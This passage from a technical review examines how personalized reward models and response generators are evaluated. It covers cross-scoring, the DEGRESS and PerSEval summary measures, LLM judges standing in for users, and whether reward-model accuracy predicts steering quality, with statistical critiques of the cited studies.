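Zhang and colleagues did find signs that their model, P-GenRM, uses the history. Versions trained with one, two, three and four earlier choices per user reached 59.8, 64.6, 72.7 and 72.5 percent accuracy on Chatbot Arena. However, the version with one choice did worse than the reward model that had none, so a very short history may mislead the model. When P-GenRM used the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, accuracy fell by about six points on Chatbot Arena and eight on PRISM. The best results, 75.9 percent on Chatbot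 Arena and 68.1 percent on PRISM, came from combining the user's own preferences with those of similar users and averaging the scores from 16 separate scoring schemes for the user. Without similar users, averaging 16 schemes gave 73.9 and 66.7 percent, and averaging 32 gave 75.6 and 67.7 percent, so most of the gain was possible without them.

The reported errors come from five repeated runs, so they measure how much the results vary between runs but not how much they would change with other users. The Chatbot Arena part has only 131 users. In PRISM, every pair of responses to a message becomes a comparison, so four responses give six overlapping comparisons. Resampling by user would account for this overlap.

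Accuracy by type of user is similarly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users into 50 groups with similar inferred preferences and found accuracies between 58 and 75 percent, with a standard deviation of four points across groups. They interpret this as stable performance across large and small groups. But the median group had only 105 comparisons, which gives its accuracy a standard error of nearly five points. The results are therefore consistent with equal performance, but also with moderate differences between groups.

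P-GenRM's test on new users has even less resolution. It compares reward models' rankings of six generators on *LaMP-QA*, the collection of Stack Exchange questions, with a ranking based on each user's rubric. P-GenRM's average correlation was 0.638, ahead of 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. With six generators and no ties, the smallest possible change in this correlation is 0.057. The scores are averaged over three categories of question, so one such change in a single category would equal the gap between the two models. A reward model could also do well on this test by recognising which generators are better in general.

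Both research groups used their reward models to improve generators. Jin, Li and colleagues used theirs to select generated responses as training data, a method called rejection sampling, and report that this improved their fine-tuned generators. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with P-GenRM's scores and had three LLM judges rate how well the responses suited each user. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.16 without this training. They didn't train a generator with the preference-blind reward model for comparison, so some of the increase may reflect better responses for everyone.

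## Scoring a response generator

A reward model chooses among responses that already have labels, but a generator writes new responses that have none. The experimenter can't assume that a response suits a user just because it was generated for her, since that is what the test is meant to measure. Usually an LLM judge that has been given the user's preference rates the response in her place, but the experimenter can also use a reward model or compare the response with text the user wrote.

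A single rating from a judge standing in for a user is hard to interpret. If the judge gives 8 out of 10 to a response written for that user, the response may suit her particularly well, it may be good enough to please anyone, or the judge may be lenient.

### Rating every response for every user

Cross-scoring separates these explanations. The generator writes one response for each preference, and the judge rates every response under every preference, without knowing which profile the generator received. With $K$ preferences, this takes $K^2$ ratings per prompt. Suppose users A and B ask the same question, and the experimenter also has the judge rate a generic response:

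| Response | Rated for A | Rated for B |
|---|---|---|
| Written for A | 8 | 6 |
| Written for B | 7 | 7 |
| Generic | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The matched ratings, 8 and 7, average 7.5, and the mismatched ratings, 6 and 7, average 6.5. The matched average is one point higher, so the generator tracks the users' preferences.

B is better off with her own response, which scores 7 for her, than with the other response, which scores 6. Her response also scores 7 for the other user, but that doesn't show that the generator ignored her. It is safer to compare two responses for one user (down a column) than one response for two users (along a row), because comparing along a row mixes fit with how strict the judge is under each preference.

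The generic response also averages 7.5, so tracking the users' preferences did not raise the average score. Tracking raised A's score by half a point but lowered B's by the same amount, which is a reason to report results for each user.

For any number of preferences, let $S_{ij}$ be the rating under preference $j$ of the response written for preference $i$, and let $S_{0j}$ be the rating of the generic response. Tracking $T$ and gain $G$ are then

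$$T = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \big(S_{ii} - S_{0i}\big)$$

With two preferences, $T$ equals $h$, the measure of tracking for reward models. Suppose each rating is a sum $q_i + l_j + f_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the general appeal of response $i$, $l_j$ is the judge's leniency under preference $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is how well the response fits the preference. Each response and each preference has the same weight in the matched and mismatched averages, so the biases $q$ and $l$ cancel and $T$ depends only on fit. In $G$, leniency cancels but general appeal doesn't, because the generic response is a different text.

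With two users, the gain is half the tracking score, minus any loss of general appeal. The four ratings of the tailored responses average 7, half a point below the generic response. The generator gained half a point through fit but lost half a point in general appeal, so there was no net gain.

A generator can also show a gain without tracking. If the judge gave both tailored responses 8 for both users, the gain would be half a point and the tracking score would be zero. The generator may have written one good compromise for everyone, or the profile may have led it to write more carefully. Users benefit either way, but the generator has not adapted to them. The choice of baseline also matters. Spohn and colleagues more than doubled a judge's personalization rating by telling a model to pretend it knew the user. A useful second baseline is therefore a response generated with the same instruction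 to personalize but no information about the user.

Generators also tend to produce a different response each time, so one response per user is a small sample. Averaging the ratings of several responses per preference reduces this noise.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison should include a generic response. The study tested 21 models on ten tasks with synthetic users, whose preferences the models could discover by asking questions for up to five turns. In 29.0 percent of cases, the attempt to personalize matched the user's preferences worse than a generic response did. The models asked only 1.42 questions on average, so many of these failures probably happened because the models never discovered the relevant preferences. Personalization may still help on average, since the other cases may include large gains.

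### Measuring distances between texts

Personalized summaries can be scored without a judge. Several readers each write the summary they would have wanted of the same article, and software compares these reference texts with the model's output. Vansh and colleagues introduced one such measure, EGISES, in 2023. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024) restated it as a score called DEGRESS and then added a penalty for inaccuracy.

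The summaries a model writes for two readers should differ about as much as the summaries those readers want. *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?* (2024) applies this idea to large language models.

For one article $d$, let $u_j$ be reader $j$'s reference text and $s_j$ the model's summary for her. Let $\sigma$ now stand for a distance between two texts, from 0 for identical texts to 1. With $n$ readers, the score for reader $j$ is

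$$\text{DEGRESS}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\min(X_{jk},Y_{jk})+\epsilon}{\max(X_{jk},Y_{jk})+\epsilon}$$

$$X_{jk} = a_{jk}\,\sigma(u_j,u_k), \qquad Y_{jk} = b_{jk}\,\sigma(s_j,s_k)$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The weights give more influence to readers whose texts are far from reader $j$'s, relative to her text's distance from the article:

$$a_{jk} = \frac{\exp\big(\sigma(u_j,u_k)/\sigma(u_j,d)\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(\sigma(u_j,u_l)/\sigma(u_j,d)\big)}$$

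The weights $b_{jk}$ do the same for the model's summaries. The system's DEGRESS is the average over readers and articles, and EGISES is $1 - \text{DEGRESS}$, so a good system has a high DEGRESS and a low EGISES.

Suppose two readers' references are 0.6 apart, but the model's summaries for them are only 0.15 apart. Without the weights, the ratio for the pair is $0.15/0.6 = 0.25$, meaning the summaries differ only a quarter as much as the references do. If every text is 0.8 from the article, the weights lower the ratio to about 0.20.

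The published sum also compares each reader with herself, so the final score differs from the pair's ratio. In a self-comparison, both distances are zero and the ratio is $\epsilon/\epsilon = 1$. With two readers and no weights, the score is $(1 + 0.25)/2$, or about 0.63. A model that gave four readers the same summary would still score about 0.25, so a DEGRESS above zero is no evidence that the model tracks readers' preferences.

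Now suppose the model's summaries are 0.6 apart, but each reader gets the one meant for the other. The ratio is 1, the best possible. DEGRESS never compares a reader's summary with her own reference, so it can't detect the swap. Cross-scoring would detect it, because the mismatched ratings would be higher than the matched ones, making $T$ negative.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove the general point geometrically. If the model's summaries rotate together around the article, their distances from the article and from each other stay the same, and so does DEGRESS, but their distances from the readers' references can change a great deal. In one of their examples, Alice follows news about civilians in a war and Bob follows the battles. A model that gives one a summary about a prime minister and the other a summary about protests distinguishes between them but matches neither reader's interests. Dasgupta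 and colleagues therefore say that DEGRESS measures "responsiveness", which is necessary but not sufficient for personalization.

#### The accuracy penalty

PerSEval multiplies each reader's DEGRESS by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the summaries move away from the references. Let $\delta_j = \sigma(s_j,u_j)$ be the distance between reader $j$'s summary and her reference, $m$ the smallest such distance for the article, and $\bar\delta$ the average. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, the measure is

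$$\text{PerSEval}_j = \text{DEGRESS}_j \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+10^{\alpha}\exp\big(-10^{\beta}(P + Q_j)\big)}\right)$$

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{\gamma}\exp\big(\!-\!10\,\frac{m}{1-m}\big)}, \qquad Q_j = \frac{1}{1+10^{\gamma}\exp\big(\!-\!10\,\frac{\delta_j-m}{\bar\delta-m}\big)}$$

$P$ is large when even the model's best summary of the article is inaccurate. $Q_j$ is large when reader $j$'s summary is much less accurate than the best one. The settings are $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1.7$ and $\gamma=4$.

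In the swapped example, each summary is at a distance of 0.6 from the correct reference, so $P$ is about 0.997 and the factor is practically zero. The model's PerSEval score is therefore also close to zero, despite its perfect DEGRESS.

However, the formula's penalty rises abruptly. If both summaries are 0.40 from their references, the model keeps 96 percent of its DEGRESS, but at 0.45 it keeps only about 0.2 percent. $Q_j$ is just as abrupt. If two readers' summaries are 0.20 and 0.21 from their references, the second reader's score falls almost to zero. Anyone who uses PerSEval should also report DEGRESS and accuracy separately, since a small change in accuracy can greatly change the combined score.

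#### What the validation found

Dasgupta and colleagues asked 169 graduate students to rate how similar the two headlines were in each of six pairs for a news article. One pair came from two readers and the other five came from models, but the students did not know which was which. Dasgupta and colleagues then calculated PerSEval with these ratings in place of computed distances. Across ten models, the correlation between the standard and human-rated versions was 0.73. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.62, and the Kendall rank correlation was 0.42, which means that the two versions ordered about 32 of the 45 pairs of models the same way.

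These results support the measure less than they may seem to. The students judged only similarity. Dasgupta and colleagues used automatic measures in place of human judgments of accuracy, so the study didn't test whether people would apply PerSEval's penalty. They also chose $\beta=1.7$ because it gave the highest correlation with the same human ratings.

The choice of models may have helped too. Five of the ten were personalized systems that inferred readers' interests from their past reading. The other five were ordinary summarizers that received each reader's reference headline along with the article, so they could copy the headline. With the best-performing distance measure, the ordinary summarizers scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the personalized systems between 0.01 and 0.05. If the students also rated the ordinary summarizers higher, a measure that separated the two groups but ordered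 the models within each group at random would have an average Kendall correlation of about 0.56, higher than the reported 0.42.

The penalty made little difference to the ranking. With the same distance measure, EGISES and PerSEval ordered only one of the 45 pairs of models differently. A model can in theory be responsive but inaccurate, but this rarely affected how these ten models ranked. The choice of distance measure mattered more. In one comparison, PerSEval's Spearman correlation with the students' ratings was 0.69 using the best distance measure and between −0.28 and 0.15 using the other six.

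Researchers, including members of the group that created PerSEval, still use it. *Not All Is Lost* (Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that PerSEval scores can rise substantially while standard measures of overlap with the reference change little. In *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (Chatterjee, Kanjaria and colleagues, 2026), adding one component to the model's memory of the user raised a PerSEval score for headlines from 0.182 to 0.355. Such increases may come from better tracking of user preferences, but some of the summaries may also have crossed the steep part of PerSEval's penalty.

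These measures are hard to use for chatbots mainly because they require reference texts. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (Chatterjee, Sonawane and colleagues, 2025) found only a few real-world datasets in which several users had written or rated summaries of the same document, notably PENS, which supplied the headlines above, and PersonalSum, which is in Norwegian. Chatbot users rarely write the answer they want. Even if they did, a different response could suit them just as well.

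### Choosing a stand-in for the user

Without reference texts, the experimenter can give an LLM judge the user's preference and ask how well each response fits it. Judges often rate one aspect at a time. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives a list of requirements from the user's history and scores a response by the share it meets:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}(\hat y \models r_j)$$

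Here $m$ is the number of requirements, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the response $\hat y$ meets requirement $r_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. *CoPA* (2026) allows partial credit, scoring a response 0 if it violates or ignores a preference, 1 if it partially matches the preference and 2 if it fully matches.

*PrefDisco* also weights the aspects by their importance to the user. Suppose a patient gives a weight of 0.7 to empathy and 0.3 to plain language. A response that scores 5 for empathy and 2 for plain language gets a weighted total of 4.1, while one that scores 3 and 5 gets 3.6. With equal weights, the second response would win by 4.0 to 3.5. Because the weights can change which response counts as personalized, anyone who invents them for a test should check whether its conclusions hold under other plausible values.

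A judge that applies a stated preference well may still disagree with the person who holds it. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested how well models predict people's preferences from descriptions of those people, and found low agreement with the people's own answers. The descriptions often contained little that would help predict the answer. When the models also stated how certain they were, their most certain predictions were right more than 80 percent of the time. Human annotators who read the same kind of description did about as well as the models overall, so replacing the LLM judge with a human who doesn't know the person doesn't solve the problem.

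#### A judge that reads the person's past judgments

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, gave the judge a person's past judgments instead of a description. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and made 4,200 judgments in total. They could choose either response or "neutral". For each annotator, the judge received one to eight examples from a pool of 40 and predicted the annotator's choices on 60 other pairs.

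Some versions also included explanations the annotator gave while watching a replay of her own work. Others included a log of her activity, such as clicks and viewing times. The table shows how often the judge predicted the correct choice out of three. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over four models and, where the judge received examples, over different numbers of examples.

| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
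|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and activity logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Eight choices with explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs. The logs lowered accuracy. Averaged over all versions, the gain over a judge that knew nothing about the annotator was 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The setup in the last row gained 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness over the same model without examples.

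Part of the gain came from giving the judge the annotator's own examples. When He and colleagues replaced these with examples from other annotators, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. But the judge did not reliably beat a program that always predicts the annotator's most frequent choice. It was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

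He and colleagues also examined the pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. The judge predicted the annotator's choice on 36 to 37 percent of them. This is weak evidence that the judge captures individual taste, because picking one of the three choices at random would score 33 percent. He and colleagues treat it as evidence because always predicting the majority's choice would score zero on these pairs.

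The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. We don't know how much better they could do, because no annotator judged the same pair twice, and an annotator may not always give the same answer.

A judge's errors can make a good generator look poor. Suppose users would choose the response written for them over one written for another user 80 percent of the time. A judge that matches their choices 60 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to who the response was for, would pick the user's own response only 56 percent of the time ($0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4$). Using more prompts would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 80.

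A personalized reward model, such as P-GenRM, can also score thousands of new responses in place of the user, without further work from them. But its errors can likewise hide how well a good generator tracks the user's preferences.

When a synthetic user is defined by a formula, such as Zollo and colleagues' weighted sums or a simple word count, the formula gives the score for a new response directly, without a stand-in.

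### Circular judging

Language models often create the synthetic users as well as judge the responses. In *PrefDisco*, they write the user descriptions, choose which preferences matter for each task, write the scoring rubrics and play the user in conversation. If the same model does all this and also judges the responses, the test may mainly measure how well the generator's responses match that model's assumptions about people.

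Suppose a model invents a user who likes warm answers, then judges responses on her behalf. If the model treats compliments and exclamation marks as signs of warmth, it will favour responses that contain them. A generator that learned to show warmth in similar ways will get high ratings, even if most people who want warmth would find its responses insincere.

Cross-scoring doesn't remove a judge's errors about what each user prefers. If a judge gives long responses higher scores for every user, the bias raises their general appeal, $q_i$, which cancels in $T$. But if it rewards exclamation marks for the warm user and penalizes them for a reserved one, the bias changes the fit, $f_{ij}$, and the generator appears to track users better than it does.

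A shared prompt can have a similar effect even when the generator and judge are different models. If both receive the sentence "wants instructions, not reasons", the generator can repeat its words and the judge can check for them. The experimenter can make this word matching harder by giving the generator a feedback history and the judge a stated preference. Using models from different developers also helps, though they may still behave alike because of similar training data.

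Spohn and colleagues' random table of preferences goes further because the score doesn't depend on the judge's assumptions about what kind of person likes persuasive prose, although it still depends on what the judge counts as persuasive.

The most direct check is to have people judge a sample. In *PrefDisco*, three annotators decided which of 20 preferences were relevant in each of 20 scenarios. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.463, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reported accuracy against their majority vote was 61.5 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, because half of the listed preferences were meant to be relevant. This check covers the choice of preferences but not the ratings of responses, so it can't rule out circular judging.

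*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models fabricate information about users, describes a good procedure for checking a judge. A human annotator reclassified a sample of 400 claims from the roughly 144,000 that the judge had classified. The annotator saw the same facts and task as the judge, but not the judge's decision or reasoning, or which model had made the claim. For cross-scoring, the experimenter should also hide which user each response was for. Using several annotators instead of one would show how much people disagree.

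A judge's high agreement with people on one kind of task doesn't carry over to another. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found that recent judges, including GPT-5.2, agreed with people about conversations between several speakers only slightly more often than chance, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.17.

### Failures that ratings can hide

A response can mention the user's preference without acting on it. For a user who wants instructions for better bread, a generator might write, "Since you like practical advice, here is why your bread is dense", and then explain how yeast works. A careless judge may reward the opening. LLM judges may be especially prone to this because they treat too many facts about the user as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people marked about 20 percent of the listed user attributes as relevant to a prompt, while LLM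 judges marked 40 to 60 percent. To test for this, the experimenter can delete every sentence that refers to the user and have the judge rate the rest. If most of the tracking disappears, the generator was mainly restating the user's preferences instead of acting on them.

A generator can also fail by exaggerating the preferred style. A user who likes short answers may get three words, and one who likes some technical detail may get a page of jargon. The trained generator that wrote empty summaries for people who preferred short ones is the extreme case. Exaggeration can raise measured tracking because the judge scores a more extreme response higher under one preference and lower under the opposite one.

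*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) guards against exaggeration by telling the judge the user's preferred level of a quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, and asking whether the response matches that level instead of how strongly it shows the quality. A response gets the top rating for a perfect match and a low one if it goes too far in either direction. The experimenter can also add a user with a moderate preference to the test. If the generator writes the same three-word answer for someone who wants "fairly short" and someone who wants "as short as possible", it is following the direction of the preference but not its strength.

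Adapting a response can also make it wrong. *PrefDisco* scores correctness separately from fit, using tasks with known answers. Attempts to personalize lowered accuracy by 3.5 percent in mathematics and raised it by 3.1 percent in social reasoning. Averaging correctness and fit into one number could let a pleasant explanation make up for a wrong answer, so it is better to report the share of responses that are correct and fit the user better than the generic response does. Open questions such as the one about dense bread have no answer key, so someone who hasn't seen the user's profile has to check the facts.

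## Whether a better reward model gives better personalized responses

A developer usually wants a reward model to steer a generator, but most tests measure how well it ranks finished responses. Choosing the reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy makes sense only if that accuracy predicts the quality of the steered responses. Two studies of personalization reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

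### Three ways to steer a generator

In best-of-N selection, all N responses come from one generator and one prompt, so they tend to be alike, whereas the two responses in a test pair are usually written to differ. Scoring more responses also gives the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. If it badly overrates one response in 50, 4 percent of pairs will contain an overrated response, but 73 percent of pools of 64 will, and the system will probably choose one.

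Reward-guided decoding steers the generator while it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the token $v$ with the highest combined score:

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}v \mid z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator's probability, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $z$ is the information about the user, and $w$ is the weight on the reward. The reward model now has to score unfinished sentences. After "Leave the", it must predict whether the rest will suit the bread user who wants instructions.

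Reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the generator itself by training it to write responses that score highly. The generator tends to write more of whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model recognises instructions only by their commanding verbs. It would rank the two bread responses correctly for both users, but it could train the generator to write strings of commands. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that this problem, called reward hacking, may be worse for personalized reward models because they learn from so little feedback.

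Pairwise accuracy also ignores how much the scores differ. Best-of-N selection needs only the ranking, but the other two methods also depend on the size of the differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives the generator's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. A less accurate reward model that separates the responses clearly can therefore work better for training. The spread of scores also depends on the generator's responses, so the best reward model for one generator may not be the best for another.

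### Policy accuracy

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* focuses on reward-guided decoding, on the grounds that training a generator for each user is too resource-intensive and best-of-N selection is too slow. It introduces policy accuracy, the share of pairs in which the combined score used for decoding is higher for the preferred response. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 0.2, but the generator's probabilities put the other one ahead by 0.5. If $w$ is 1, the combined score favors the wrong response even though the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

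The researchers first tested summaries of Reddit posts, with users who each had one of two style preferences. They ranked the methods by reward-model accuracy and by policy accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for the three generator sizes. One method, which trains a small network for each user, had a reward-model accuracy of 77 percent but a policy accuracy of only 50 to 55 percent. Without a reward model, the generators reached a policy accuracy of 62 to 65 percent. LoRe did well on both measures, with a reward-model accuracy of 83 percent and a policy accuracy of 81 percent.

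However, only eight methods have both figures. With eight unrelated methods, tau has a standard error of about 0.29, so these results are also compatible with a moderate link.

On PRISM, the researchers report that Poddar and colleagues' method overtook an ordinary reward model, one without user information, when they measured policy accuracy instead of reward-model accuracy. But the method scored between 63.8 and 66.4 percent, depending on the generator, compared with 64.5 percent for the ordinary model. The test used one comparison for each of 139 users, which gives a standard error of about four points, so the two are practically equal. The small sample also affected reward-model accuracy. The ordinary model scored 77.9 percent on that sample but 64.5 percent on the full test set, where it led Poddar and colleagues' method by about four points instead of ten.

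### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To test newly generated text, the team built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The preferred response is the author's own title, and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar abstract. The team first used a language model to write the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could detect the machine-written text.

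The generator writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the author's. The table shows results for a generator with 7 billion parameters. Accuracies are percentages, and ROUGE-1 runs from 0 to 100.

| Steering method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
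| Ordinary reward model that averages scores over all tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
| PReF, which infers a user's taste from similar users | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| Random examples in the prompt | | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | | | 48.9 |

The first ordinary reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles they produced scored the same. PReF was barely better than chance at ranking, yet it produced titles almost as close to the authors' own. The token-averaging model had the highest policy accuracy in the table and the worst titles. Across all methods and generator sizes, neither kind of accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1.

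The scores may be too similar to support a conclusion about accuracy, though. At all four generator sizes, the first ordinary reward model, LoRe and a third method were within 0.05 points of one another. If the reward models had much influence on the text, their disagreements about which titles are better should have produced more varied scores. Perhaps they barely changed the text, and the small gain over the unsteered generator came from the decoding procedure. Running the same procedure with $w = 0$ would test this. If so, the experiment can't show whether an accurate reward model would help when given more influence.

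The pairs are also a weak test of personalization. Each rejected title belongs to another paper, so a reward model can often reject it because it doesn't match the abstract. That would explain how the ordinary models got about 85 percent right without any information about the author.

The study also shows why experimenters should never evaluate responses with the reward model that steered them: the test is circular. When each reward model compared the responses it had steered with unsteered ones, the ordinary model scored the steered responses higher 99.9 percent of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. Even a small, consistent difference in format could produce that result.

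Retrieved examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model for the larger generators, beating the best reward-guided method by 1.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 2.9 with 7 billion. With half a billion parameters, they scored slightly below the unsteered generator. The researchers recommend examples over reward models for generators with at least 3 billion parameters. That is sensible advice for writing titles, but the gain may not all come from personalization, because examples also show the generator what titles in a field look like. The falsely labelled examples in Zollo and colleagues' experiment similarly showed the generator what good writing looks like.

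#### What word overlap misses

Suppose an author's title is "Cold kitchens make dense bread". The title "Dense bread and cold kitchens: an experimental study" shares four words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 62. "Chilly rooms give heavy loaves" shares none and gets zero, although it is a short, plain claim like the author's. ROUGE-1 therefore measures matching topic words more reliably than matching style, and it gives low scores to titles the author might have liked just as much. The study also reports BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, and those scores were also almost identical for most reward-guided methods.

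Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, generated 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets and compared each response with a reference text by the user. The same response scored highest on both ROUGE-L, which measures overlap of words in the same order, and BLEU, another overlap measure, for only 12 to 37 percent of prompts.

They also used ROUGE-L to choose the best response, to see how much a perfect selector could gain. The gain kept growing as the number of responses increased to 64. The best of four general reward models, which received the user's profile, achieved at most 23 percent of that gain, and less than 12 percent on eight of the nine datasets. Some of the gain is luck, since the highest of 64 scores will include accidental overlap with the reference text.

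However, when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of these reward models on the generator's own responses, labelled by ROUGE-L, it beat the general models on every dataset. Reward models can therefore improve selection when they are trained on the kind of responses they will choose among. Some of the improvement may come from learning what the reference texts have in common rather than what each user likes.

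### The case for accuracy

*Personalized RewardBench* concludes that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well it will steer a generator. Each of six reward models was used with a generator of half a billion parameters, first to choose among 16 responses and then to train the generator with PPO. An LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's true rubric. Unsteered responses averaged 0.136. The table gives averages across the three question categories, with ranks in brackets.

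| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

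The main evidence is a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which was 0.918 for best-of-16 selection and 0.927 for PPO. It starts from the sum

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=0}^{5}\frac{2^{\,\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+2)}$$

where $i$ is a model's place in the accuracy ranking, counting from zero, and $\text{rel}_i$ runs from 6 for the model that steered best to 1 for the worst. Dividing by the sum for a perfect ranking gives NDCG.

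These values are less impressive than they look. The best model contributes 63 to the numerator, the second-best 31 and the worst 1. A random order of six models therefore scores about 0.70 on average, and any order that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90. InternLM2 7B ranked first on both accuracy and steering, and that match accounts for most of the result.

Spearman's correlation, which uses the whole ranking more evenly, was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking of six models would score at least as high about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for PPO.

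The smallest InternLM2 model was the least accurate by more than 11 points but ranked second at steering with both methods. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. One model therefore determines whether the link looks weak or strong, and six models are too few to tell whether it is an exception.

The paper argues that the rankings are reliable because each model's accuracy has a narrow 95 percent interval, about three points either way. But those intervals only show how much accuracy would vary with other prompts. The correlation would also vary with other reward models, and the study has only six, from two families. Measuring the accuracy of those six precisely doesn't show whether accuracy predicts better personalized responses. Even the accuracy ranking is partly uncertain, since two of the Skywork models differ by only 0.1 points.

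The PPO results look unstable too. Training omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator. Two of the six reward models made the generator worse on average. Skywork 8B raised the generator's score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but lowered its score on society questions from 0.138 to 0.022. Repeating the training several times with each reward model would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

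All six reward models scored responses without the user's profile. The experiment therefore tests whether reward models that are better at judging general quality help a generator cover more of what users want. It doesn't test whether reward models that are better at tracking individual users' preferences lead to more personalized responses.

### A comparison that could settle the question

The two studies give developers good reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone. A high score may justify shortlisting a model, but developers still have to test it with the generator and steering method they intend to use. Both studies measured accuracy on one-sided pairs that a model could often get right without user information, so neither shows that tracking user preferences better is useless.

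For reward models in general, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison large enough to show that more accurate models tend to choose better responses. It had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to questions from seven tests, including mathematics and coding. The models' accuracy on the paper's benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

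The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train generators with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators. Results were much worse when the reward model and generator had different starting models. *Personalized RewardBench* used a Qwen generator with reward models from other families, so a similar mismatch may have affected its PPO results.

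A personalized version of this comparison could start with about 40 reward models that vary in how well they track users. If the rankings were unrelated, Spearman's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.16 with 40 models, compared with 0.45 with six. The experimenter would first measure each model's set accuracy and tracking, $h$, on a counterfactual response set. For each prompt in a separate group, the generator would then write one pool of responses without any user information. Each reward model would choose a response from that pool for each of two users with opposed preferences.

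Any difference between the two choices would come from the reward model, because the generator never saw a profile. People or an independent judge would rate both choices for both users. A preference-blind reward model would choose the same response twice and get a tracking score $T$ of zero. If reward models with higher set accuracy or $h$ also had higher $T$, accuracy on fixed responses would be a useful guide for best-of-N selection. The experimenter should check that this relationship still holds among reward models with similar general quality.

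The pools are reusable, so adding another reward model only requires scoring the responses and rating the ones it selects. Reward-guided decoding and reinforcement learning need their own comparisons, probably with fewer models, because each reward model leads to new text.

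## Giving the model the wrong user's profile

Testing a model on a counterfactual response set requires knowing what a second user would have preferred for the same prompt. Records of real people rarely include this, because they usually contain only the response that the person who asked the question chose or wrote. A wrong-user control needs only that one response. The experimenter keeps the prompt and uses the recorded response as the correct answer, replaces the user's profile with another user's, and measures how far performance falls.

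A model that ignores the profile performs just as well with the wrong one, so a drop in performance shows that the model uses the profile, but it doesn't show which part matters. Suppose the user who asks about dense bread has a history full of baking questions, and the replacement history is about tax returns. The model may do worse because it can no longer infer what this user likes, or just because the new history has nothing to do with baking.

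### What each replacement changes

| Replacement | What it keeps | What can cause a loss besides missing preferences |
|---|---|---|
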